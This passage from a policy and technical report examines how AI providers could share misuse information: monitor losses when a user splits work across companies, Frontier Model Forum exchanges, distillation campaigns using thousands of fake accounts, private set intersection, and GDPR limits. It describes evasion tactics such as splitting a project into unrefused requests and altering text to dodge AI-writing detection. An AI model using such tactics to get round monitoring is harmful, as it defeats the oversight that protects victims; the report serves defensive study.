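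The experiments support the general conclusion that a monitor loses detections when part of the history is missing. Magnet's record of capabilities can only grow, so removing sessions cannot bring a user closer to being flagged. The number of detections lost would depend on which sessions go to the other company. The session-by-session detector still saw every session, so its 44.6% is not a lower limit. A company could compensate by lowering its threshold, but it would then flag more innocent users.

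Magnet's record also suggests that two companies could combine their lists of what a user had obtained instead of exchanging a single score. This would preserve the combinations that a score leaves out, but the companies would have to agree on a common list of capabilities, and each would disclose more about the user. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Researchers could make a first measurement with existing datasets by splitting each simulated user's sessions between two imaginary companies. They could then compare how well a monitor performs with one company's sessions, with the scores the companies exchange, and with the full history. The result would be an optimistic estimate of what sharing could recover, because the companies would know for certain which accounts belonged to the same person.

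## Deciding what developers tell one another

When Anthropic exposed the dating-app studio, it shared different findings with different audiences. It published the studio's web domains, an IP address and the names of its apps. It gave Apple and Google the identities behind the app-store listings and details of how the apps had got past review. It gave the other model providers the details that concerned their own models.

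Any company that wants help tracing misuse across providers must decide how much to disclose. Disclosing more makes it easier for the recipient to find the right user, but it also exposes more people and gives a competitor more of the company's data.

### Six kinds of information

A provider can share anything from a one-line description of a scam to everything a customer typed. The lifetimes below are rough estimates from the published cases, since nobody appears to have measured them across AI companies.

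| What a company shares | What the recipient can do | How quickly it goes stale | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Look for similar behaviour | Slowly, often over months | Hardly anyone |
| Prompt pattern | Search its logs for the same wording | As soon as the actor rewrites the prompt | People who happen to use similar wording |
| Infrastructure indicator, such as an IP address | Find accounts that connect from it | Within days to months | Everyone who shares the connection |
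| Account identifier, such as an email address | Look up a particular customer | When the actor opens a new account | The account holder, who may be innocent |
| Risk score | Add another company's suspicion to its own | At least as fast as the identifier it comes with | The account holder, now with an accusation attached |
| Full transcript | Judge the conduct for itself | Slowly, as evidence | The user and everyone mentioned in the text |

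A description of general methods stays useful until actors change how they work. In 2025 Anthropic dealt with a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for scammers, and the studio it found in 2026 was doing much the same on a larger scale. A company that knew of the first case would have had a fair idea what to look for, though it would still have had to distinguish the scam from ordinary companion apps.

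A prompt pattern is more precise. In the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba added the same fixed text to every request. Another provider could search its logs for that text without knowing anything about the sender. Such a pattern may not last long, though. In another campaign, operators sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and kept the ones that worked.

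A provider can use an IP address to find accounts directly, but several people may share that address. Anthropic traced one virology grant application to a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a second provider had blocked the relay, all of them would have lost access through it because of one customer.

Email addresses and other account details are the quickest way to find the same customer elsewhere, but the customer may be a victim. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an API key from one target and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anyone who looked up the key's owner would have found the company it was stolen from.

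A developer that shares a risk score has to send an identifier with it, so the recipient learns everything the identifier reveals, and also that the user is under suspicion, but not why. If the sender's classifier has mistaken a security tester for an intruder, the recipient cannot see the mistake and may treat its own weak suspicion as confirmed.

Only a transcript lets the recipient check that judgement, but sharing one is by far the most intrusive option. In the Mexican break-in, OpenAI's records of the attacker's requests would have contained government data, and forwarding them would have given one more company a copy. A transcript may also contain the words of people who never chose to use the provider. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's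 model, Kimi.

The ranking has exceptions, since an email address marked "suspected bioterrorist" could do its owner more harm than a transcript with every name removed. In many cases a company could send a prompt pattern first and disclose an account only if the recipient found a match. Most innocent customers' details would then never leave the company that holds them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

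The most prominent formal channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), its executive director told a US House of Representatives subcommittee that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in models or their safeguards, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons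 or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on the first year, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared information in these categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

That work is useful, but it mostly concerns how models fail. The Forum didn't say how many reports there were or give an example of one member finding a user through another's tip. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing jailbreaks would help people who want to use them. Publishing the number of tips and resulting bans would carry little of that risk, and without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the channel has helped catch anyone.

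The Forum also planned a pilot with non-member companies, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's announcements page, *FMF Information Sharing*, includes an issue brief from May 2026 but no announcement that the pilot has begun.

### Whether a paying customer is a "threat"

The Forum's published definition covers threats "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". This fits breaking into a company to steal a model, or using another person's API key. It fits less well when a fraudster opens an account in their own name, pays the bill and asks for polite emails in French, because the company has authorised the access, the model is working as intended, and the target is a stranger who receives the emails.

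The Forum describes its sharing as "narrowly scoped" and concerned with information unique to frontier AI. This suggests that it does not cover phishing, since emails that trick people into paying existed long before language models. One could argue that using a model for fraud is unauthorised access, because it breaks the provider's rules and the provider never agreed to help with it. On that reading, though, every breach of the terms of service would be a threat to frontier AI, including a student's use of a model for forbidden homework.

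Whether the definition covers a known case often depends on how the user obtained the model's help. The dating-app studio probably qualifies because it bought access through resellers to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, not because it deceived people. The definition would probably not cover a similar studio that operated in a permitted country with accounts in its own name. It covers jailbreaks because they are a form of manipulation, but a user who divides the same project into requests that no model refuses may never manipulate anything. The published definition is therefore weakest for decomposition, where each company most needs the other's records.

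Two details support a broader reading. The Forum lists "potential threat actors" among its examples of what members may share, and its stated aim is to manage risks to public safety, including advanced cyber threats. The Forum has also arranged for researchers at other companies to hear lessons from OpenAI's threat reports, which do cover customers who misuse ordinary accounts. But it described those sessions as preliminary briefings on published work, separately from the three categories. The full agreement may be clearer than the published summary, but a lawyer relying on the summary alone would have reason to hesitate before approving the release of the email address of a customer who misused an ordinary account.

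Members have also helped one another in ways the definition doesn't cover. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan tweets, for instance, concerned an influence campaign.

### Distillation campaigns

Companies routinely distil their own models, training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. US developers are concerned about distillation campaigns in which a rival covertly collects their models' answers, often through thousands of fake accounts.

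Anthropic reported in February 2026 that such campaigns had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could also produce, so the scale becomes obvious only when someone groups the accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the developers Anthropic identified.

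In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect these campaigns. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carried Bloomberg's text. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The report does not specify whether the companies were exchanging account details or only descriptions of methods.

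Developers have an obvious commercial reason for the cooperation. A copied model competes with the original at a lower price, and one person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. When someone uses a chatbot for a romance scam, by contrast, the victims bear the loss and the provider still collects its fee. A company that pays to help a competitor catch the scammer gets little of the benefit.

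Information about distillation is also easier for developers to share. Fake accounts and stolen cards fit the Forum's definition of a threat. Companies run the campaigns, so there is less risk of accusing a private person. The campaigns also involve millions of exchanges, which give investigators far more evidence than a few translated emails would.

The companies also give a safety reason. The student model may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer releases it for download, anyone can use it unmonitored. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the government also dealt with distillation. This argument may well be right, but it supports the same policy as the commercial one, so we cannot tell from the companies' behaviour which of the two motivated them.

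Commercial self-defence may not have been the first reason developers shared information. Members of the Forum were already exchanging jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had found links between influence operations in 2025. The effort against distillation is the clearest publicly confirmed case of several competitors working together to detect particular adversaries.

It is too early to tell whether the cooperation is working. In its September report, Anthropic attributed further campaigns since February to seven Chinese developers. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. Anthropic does not say whether information from OpenAI or Google helped it find any of the campaigns.

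One of these campaigns did involve two American providers. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, collected answers about cybersecurity from a competitor's leading model and had Claude grade them. Anthropic's logs would therefore have contained some of the competitor's answers, which are direct evidence of activity at another provider that one company's logs usually lack.

### What public reports can do

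Companies can also help one another by publishing what they find. In 2025, OpenAI recognised an actor in Anthropic's public report as one it knew from an earlier influence operation, "A2Z". OpenAI thanked its competitor for "timely and detailed reporting" but did not explain which details identified the actor.

This match required no special agreement, and any other provider could have compared the same reports. However, OpenAI had published its own account of A2Z in October 2024, so half of the comparison was already public. Reports help only if someone at another company reads them and checks old cases against new ones.

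They are also slow. The IP address that Anthropic published for the dating-app studio in September 2026 dates from April, five months earlier. Anthropic included that date, so readers can judge how much weight to give a match.

The people described in public reports can read them too. OpenAI found a scam network asking ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing. Public reports are therefore better suited to describing methods that are hard to change than details that are easy to remove.

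### Plans for a national sharing centre

Other industries exchange security information through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which collect warnings from members and pass them on. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector such as water or finance.

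Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described a "pre-decisional memo" that was still moving through government. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), he knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. News coverage up to mid-November does not indicate that the centre has opened.

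The government has meanwhile turned its attention to other bodies. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws found with AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes participation as voluntary. Gold Eagle helps companies fix the same flaw without duplicating work, but it was not set up to tell one AI provider about another's customers.

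A newer White House AI task force is also looking at attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes a 12 November meeting about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Reports from these potential victims could alert a provider to misuse that looked ordinary in its own logs. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussion of the group has left out CISA, the agency with the most obvious claim to run an AI-ISAC, and that experts expect this to make cooperation with infrastructure operators harder. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a think tank, notes that the administration's approach also relies on voluntary cooperation under a 2015 cybersecurity law that is close to expiring.

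Researchers still favour the idea, often for reasons other than customer misuse. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend an AI-ISAC that would connect developers with national security agencies, because they are concerned that an adversary might secretly tamper with a model. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders to rank possible security measures, and information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is evidence that people in the field want more sharing, but it covers threats to AI systems as well as threats that use them, and it does not show which customer data anyone should exchange.

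Another proposal, from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make AI an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Companies would gain access to federal threat intelligence, but a former homeland security official predicted a bureaucratic fight over who should lead.

Meserole would rather improve the existing channels, which he expects to be faster than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has a stake in keeping them, but trust between competitors does take time to build. He also asks for guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share, which would matter just as much to a new centre.

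Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Common standards could define what a risk score means or how to label an old IP address, but it is unclear whether the new body will deal with misuse at all.

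### How sharing fails

Free-riding is a problem in any voluntary scheme. Each company pays for its own investigations, but the benefit of a tip goes to whoever receives it, so each member does best by receiving tips and sharing few. The Forum's published descriptions include no minimum contribution for members.

Cybersecurity companies have found ways to encourage members of sharing groups to contribute data as well as receive it. Jeremy Brown's *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026) reports that his security firm, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance and in return receives other members' indicators and early research. A quota based on such numbers would be easy to enforce, but members could easily meet it with worthless data. A single well-documented account can be more useful than a thousand addresses, and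 Meserole wants AI companies to favour meaningful signals over volume.

Old data wastes investigators' time and harms innocent people. Suppose a provider shares 1,000 IP addresses that malicious users control, and each month half of those they still control pass to someone else. After three months, a company that blocks the whole list would block 125 addresses that malicious users still control and 875 that now belong to other people. Attackers can also replace their accounts much faster than this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly shifted to another pool.

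A tip shared between companies can alert the actor if it leaks or if the company that receives it immediately bans the account. After such a ban, the actor may abandon every other account before the first company has finished investigating. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, and an early ban elsewhere could ruin that work. But the misuse continues while companies wait, so those that share live cases would need to agree who acts first and how long the others will hold back.

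Members may also keep quiet for legal reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, separates informal exchange among companies from formal notices to a regulator, and warns against schemes in which an informal exchange accidentally triggers a formal notice. A researcher who fears that sharing an early suspicion will start a legal deadline has a good reason to wait until they are certain, and by then the information may no longer be useful.

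The remaining weakness is that some providers do not belong to the group. The biology platform, for example, could already switch to another company's model when Claude refused. If a banned user moves to a company outside the group, the members can no longer see what the user does, and that company receives no warning.

Admitting more companies would close some of these gaps, but would also increase the risk of leaks and make free-riders harder to notice. Some companies would still be missing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all run models with many customers, so their records could help trace misuse, but they are also among the companies whose conduct the American developers are sharing information about.

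## Matching users across companies without pooling their data

Before two providers can combine evidence about a suspect, they have to find out that they serve the same person. The simplest link is an identifier the person used with both. In October 2025, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts that wrote phishing emails and developed malware. The accounts' activity resembled that of a group that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had linked to attacks on targets such as Taiwan's semiconductor industry. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

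OpenAI could make this comparison because outsiders had already reported on the address. The same operators also looked into automating their work with DeepSeek. If the only other trace of the address had been in a competitor's account records, OpenAI would have had to ask the competitor about it, revealing whom it suspected. That may be acceptable for one well-supported case, but not for thousands of accounts flagged on weak evidence, most of which belong to innocent people.

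### Why hashes protect little

Companies could exchange hashes instead of identifiers. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is designed to be hard to reverse. Two companies could therefore compare strings and see which ones match.

The recipient can get around the hashing by hashing guesses and checking them against the list. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. The recipient would then know every number on the list, including those of people who are not its customers. Trying all 4.3 billion possible addresses in IPv4, the older internet address system, would take less than five seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but a recipient could still hash every address it already knows.

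A hash function a thousand times slower would only extend the ten seconds to just under three hours. Adding a secret key to the calculation keeps outsiders from testing guesses, but both companies need the same key for their hashes to match, so each could still test guesses against the other's list.

### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection (PSI) avoids this by giving each company a secret that the other never receives. One common version uses the arithmetic behind Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method of agreeing on a shared secret over a public channel. It works because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

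1. Both companies use the same public hash function to turn each identifier into a number.
2. Each company picks a secret exponent, raises its own numbers to that power and sends the results to the other.
3. Each company raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.
4. They compare the results. An identifier on both lists has now gone through both exponents, so it produces the same number on each side.

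In a toy example, Company A's customer identifiers become 7 and 12, and Company B's become 7 and 2. A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5. After each calculation, both companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 47. For its first customer, A calculates 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, which leaves a remainder of 14.

| Customer | After its own company's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|
| A's customer 7 | 14 | **3** |
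| A's customer 12 | 36 | 18 |
| B's customer 7 | 28 | **3** |
| B's customer 2 | 32 | 9 |

If B returns A's numbers in their original order, A can see that its first customer is also B's. B learns this only if A also returns B's numbers in order or reports the match. Each company also learns how long the other's list is. A has seen 32 and 9 for B's other customer, but cannot test a guess at the identifier without knowing B's exponent. With numbers this small, A could find the exponent by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

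This protection works only if both companies enter honest lists. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, who studied how messaging apps find out which of a user's contacts have an account, point out that PSI cannot stop someone from submitting one phone number after another to see which are registered. In the same way, a provider could enter a journalist's address, or those of businesses it wants to win from a competitor. The companies could limit the length of the lists and have an auditor check that every entry had been flagged beforehand, but PSI itself does not enforce these safeguards.

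B can shuffle A's numbers before returning them, so that A learns only how many match. But A can still find out whether a particular person is B's customer by running the match twice and adding that person the second time. If the count rises from 40 to 41, the person is a customer. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a study of advertising data, counters this by adding dummy records that make the count inexact.

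The companies must also choose which customers to enter. If both enter only flagged accounts, they will find people whom both already suspect, but miss anyone whose requests looked ordinary to one of them. If A enters its flagged accounts and B enters all its customers, they can also find people whom only A suspects, but the match will disclose innocent customers of B whom A flagged by mistake. If both enter everyone, a plain match would reveal all the customers they have in common.

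### Speed and scale

Computing time is not a serious obstacle for lists of this kind. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) reports matching about a million records in 0.4 seconds over a connection of 5 gigabits a second, and in 5.9 seconds at 100 megabits a second. These times exclude setup that the companies would run beforehand. *DP-PSI* (2022) tested the Diffie-Hellman approach on lists of up to about 268 million records and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

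Hagen and colleagues judged existing protocols too slow for messaging apps with billions of users, who each expect a quick answer. Two AI providers comparing suspects would have an easier task and could run the match overnight.

### Scoring a shared customer

Matching flagged accounts does little to detect a project that someone has carefully divided among companies. To detect it, the companies would need to combine weak suspicions about people none of them has flagged. Secure computation, a family of methods for calculating a result from inputs that stay secret, could in principle do this.

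Google already uses a simple version of this matching in advertising, which Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe in *On Deploying Secure Computing*. Two companies each have a list of users, and one also has a number for each user, such as the amount spent. The companies learn how many users they share and the sum of the numbers for those users. An advertiser can use that sum to judge whether a campaign worked, but an AI provider cannot use it to identify an individual suspect.

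Misuse detection would need a separate result for each person. In the earlier example of ten independent steps split evenly between two companies, each company could record one point for each step it saw, for a score of 5. Adding the two scores would give 10, which would correspond to the 37% probability that a single company would reach if it saw every step.

If the companies saw that total, each could subtract its own 5 and learn the other's score, so the calculation must reveal only whether the total reaches a threshold. Circuit-based PSI makes this possible by keeping the matches hidden, even from the companies, and passing them directly to a further calculation. It is slower, and the two circuit-based systems in the 2022 comparison took 17 and 37.5 seconds for about a million records on the fast connection, without any risk scoring.

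This would let providers check all their customers while revealing only those above the threshold, which neither hashes nor ordinary PSI can do. But with a threshold of 10, providers would still identify nearly two innocent people for every malicious one, even if the scores were accurate. A company could also cheat by entering a score of 9 for someone it has no reason to suspect. If the result was "yes", it would then know that the other company had given that person at least one point.

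### Giving the match to a third party

A neutral body can compare the companies' lists using simpler mathematics. The companies agree on a secret key, use it to hash their identifiers and send the hashes to the neutral body. Without the key, the body cannot hash a guessed identifier to check whether it is on a list. The companies never see one another's lists. The protection fails if the neutral body colludes with one of the companies, because together they have the key and everyone's hashes.

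*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) extends this idea to many organisations. The system finds IP addresses that appear on at least three lists. Each organisation uses a shared key to turn each address on its list into a point on a curve unique to that address. The third party, the aggregator, can recognise when three points lie on the same curve, but it can learn nothing from two. It learns which organisations have an address in common without learning the address, and tells them which of their entries matched.

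The researchers tested the system on a week of network logs from 54 Canadian institutions, which currently send such logs unprotected to a central body. In an average hour, 33 institutions took part and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator's step took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most, on a server with 80 processor cores. Preparing the points took extra time, and was about ten times slower in a version that resists collusion with the aggregator.

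The speed would probably carry over to AI providers, but the detection rule would not. The rule flags an outside address that contacts internal machines at three universities within an hour. Such contact is unusual, and Arpaci and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rule caught 95% of attacks on several institutions. But many ordinary people use three AI services, so counting appearances would make sense only if the providers compared lists of flagged accounts.

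A third party could also work without any cryptography. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) argues for central reporting of AI misuse because banned users can move to another model or use several at once. Its example is US law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find to a national centre but not to search for it. A similar centre for AI misuse could read the reports and weigh the evidence, which an aggregator of masked points cannot do. However, it would also hold a readable list of suspects from every company. De Mello Barreto also warns that requiring companies to report misuse, but not to look for it, may discourage them from looking.

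### What a match leaves unsettled

All of these methods match identical identifiers, so someone who registers with a different email address at each company will not appear in the results, however good the cryptography is. Companies can remove trivial differences, such as capital letters, before matching. They could also use a stronger identifier, such as one from an identity check, if they both had it.

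*Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) offers a partial remedy for identifiers that are similar but not identical. It matches IP addresses that are numerically close, since an attacker's machines may have neighbouring addresses. With 25,000 addresses and a distance of 128, adding every neighbour to the list would produce more than six million entries, while the paper's method needs about 200,000. But neighbouring addresses can also belong to strangers, so a wider search brings in more innocent people.

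A match also does not show that the original flag was correct. If A has mistaken a security tester for an intruder, PSI will accurately find the same tester at B, and B's classifier may have made the same mistake. Masking an identifier does not by itself give a company the right to process it, since data that someone can link back to a person may still count as personal data.

### Matching people by style or behaviour

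When the identifiers differ, a company could compare how people write, when they are active and what they ask about. These comparisons can be inconclusive. In OpenAI's Korean-language case, similarities in all three were not enough for the company to say who the operators were.

The available measurements concern matching texts, which is easier than matching people. The fingerprints that Gill and colleagues designed for Microsoft's separate AI services linked related attack prompts with 79.2% accuracy in a large-scale test. This was 93% of the accuracy of a method without privacy protection, so most of the errors would have occurred anyway. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested language models on finding entries with the same meaning in different parties' private lists. The models' F1 scores, which account for both missed and false matches, ranged from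 about 0.63 to 0.78. Without added defences, one of the models revealed private entries in every adversarial test.

Two people can send similar prompts for unrelated reasons, so error rates for identifying a person could be much worse. People also write short commands to a chatbot, paste in other people's text and ask the model to rewrite their own, all of which obscure their writing style. Even a detector that wrongly matched only one person in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false matches, and at most one correct one, in a search for one suspect among ten million customers. The false matches would also be concentrated in particular groups. For example, a search based on Korean and cryptography would mostly find Korean-speaking programmers.

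Matching accounts by behaviour also intrudes on privacy more than comparing email addresses does. The provider has to analyse all its customers' writing to build profiles, which may reveal their nationality, health or working hours. The matching can also link accounts that someone, such as a journalist or a person hiding from a violent partner, has kept separate for a good reason. Changing how one writes is much harder than opening a new email account. Behavioural matching is therefore better used to choose cases for an investigator than to decide whom to ban.

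### No known trial between AI providers

No AI companies appear to have published a trial of private matching between them or a detailed proposal for one. The closest test, Microsoft's, stays within one company. Private Safety Processing, the automated system that OpenAI previewed for zero-retention customers, gives OpenAI only the category and severity of a risk. The rollout began in September 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT. The system covers only OpenAI's traffic, but a joint system could return the same kind of limited signal.

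*Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) proposed that organisations privately estimate how much their attack data overlaps before deciding whether to share any. Counting the matches between lists of 200 entries took about half a second on desktop computers of the time. As a small first trial, two AI providers could do the same with the email addresses of accounts they have already banned for serious misuse, and learn only the number in common. If each entered 10,000 addresses and 1,500 matched, they would have good reason to share more. If only three matched, they could not tell whether few people had misused both services or whether most of those who did had used a different address for each.

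## What privacy, communications and competition law allow

Private matching can show two providers that they serve the same person, but each still needs a legal right to use and disclose that person's data. In an invented example, an analyst at Provider A concludes that a customer, Eva Lindt, is using the provider's model to build fake bank login pages. The analyst wants to send Provider B Lindt's name and email address and the reason for the suspicion. Legislators wrote most of the rules that govern this message to cover other things, such as credit reports, email and network security, so several questions about whether it is legal have to be answered by analogy.

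### Who may decide to send the warning

The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, and it applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU. Company A's disclosure of the warning and company B's storage of it are separate acts, and each company must be able to justify its own.

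Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If Lindt uses A's consumer chatbot, A is the controller and can decide for itself whether to warn B. If she uses a tax adviser's app that runs on A's model, the adviser is normally the controller of her prompts. A is then a processor and may handle the prompts only on the adviser's documented instructions.

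A processor that warns B without such instructions becomes a controller for that disclosure under Article 28(10) and must justify it as a controller. It may also have broken its contract. Some contracts avoid this problem by making the provider a controller in its own right for abuse monitoring. Without such a clause, A's safest course is to tell the adviser, who is also more likely to know who Lindt is.

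The GDPR also requires A to collect data for specified purposes and not use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. OpenAI's privacy policy mentions sharing data with "industry peers" to prevent fraud, so a warning about fraud falls within a purpose that its users could have read about. If A told Lindt only that it needed her email address to run her account, A would have to assess under Article 6(4) whether the new purpose is compatible with that one. The assessment includes the possible consequences for her, which could be the loss of accounts at two companies.

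### The test for legitimate interests

A also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Lindt is unlikely to consent, and no law orders A to inform B. The most plausible ground is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how to apply this ground in its *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024), issued for public consultation. According to National Law Review's summary, A must show that it or a third party has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that Lindt's own interests and rights do not take precedence.

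In a fraud case, a legitimate interest is fairly easy to show. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, recognise fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. B's interest in keeping fraudsters off its service also counts.

A legitimate interest is harder to claim when the harm falls entirely on strangers. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that a social network could not in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with police to fight crime, because this was unrelated to its business. In its reply to the EDPB's consultation, AIG objected that the guidelines draw an artificial line between preventing fraud and dealing with criminal offences. An AI provider would also have difficulty separating the two, since a single phishing campaign both abuses its service and robs other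 people.

To show necessity, A must consider whether a less intrusive message would be enough. Sending a prompt pattern first, and Lindt's name only after B finds a match, is therefore easier to defend than sending everything at once.

The last condition requires A to weigh the warning against its effect on Lindt. The EDPB lists her reasonable expectations and any additional safeguards among the factors. The strength of the evidence should matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a project with ten steps, a provider that saw five of them would have to name about 400 innocent people to name one offender. Probably no safeguard could justify that. A would have a much better case if Lindt's email address had already sent phishing messages, as in one of OpenAI's investigations.

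Sending the user's conversations to B would be harder to justify than sending her email address. Chats can reveal a person's health, religion or politics, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using such data unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them. If B is outside the EU, A also needs an approved way to transfer the data, such as B's certification under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

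### Accusing someone of a crime

In the message, A also accuses Lindt of what is probably a criminal offence. Under Article 10, even an organisation with a legitimate interest may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards.

The CJEU has interpreted "offences" broadly. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), a case about search results, it held that information about a prosecution counts even if no court found the person guilty. It is unsettled whether a private company's suspicion counts before the police are involved. If it does, many warnings between providers would be unlawful unless a specific national law allowed them. British data protection law, which developed from the same rules, expressly includes alleged offences.

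A could report only what it observed, such as requests to copy a bank's login page, and leave out the word "fraud". This would make the message more accurate, and B could judge the facts for itself. Article 10 might still apply, though, because A's only reason for sending the message would be a suspected crime.

### What Lindt is entitled to know

When A collects Lindt's data, it must tell her who will receive the data, or at least what kinds of company. B obtains the data from someone other than Lindt, so it normally has up to a month to tell her that it holds the data and where they came from. Article 14 allows B not to tell her if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. This exception could cover an active investigation.

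Lindt can also ask A directly who received Lindt's data. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that people who ask this are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. A suspect could therefore learn of the exchange by sending one email, unless national law lets A withhold the answer to protect an investigation. A wrongly accused customer can use the same right to try to find out why two companies closed her accounts in the same week.

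### When a score counts as a decision

A could have its software send B a risk score instead of having an analyst write to B. Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A might argue that it only calculated a number and that B made the decision.

The CJEU rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but did not disclose the factors behind it or their weights, and argued that its business partners made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always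 refused the loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If the court had treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Like the bank, a provider that receives only a risk score cannot explain how it was calculated.

If B bans nearly everyone A gives a high score, A's scoring is probably a decision under Article 22. A could avoid this by having an analyst examine the evidence before the score leaves the company, provided the analyst can really change the score. Alternatively, B could use the score only as a reason to start its own investigation. It is unsettled whether losing an AI account affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. It may for a freelance programmer whose income depends on the account,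 but probably doesn't for someone who uses it for recipes.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. According to the recitals, such a law could cover fraud monitoring and the security of a service. A member state could therefore authorise automated warnings between AI providers. But the court added that national law cannot decide in advance how the interests balance, so a statute declaring every such warning lawful would probably fail.

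### When a coded identifier is personal data

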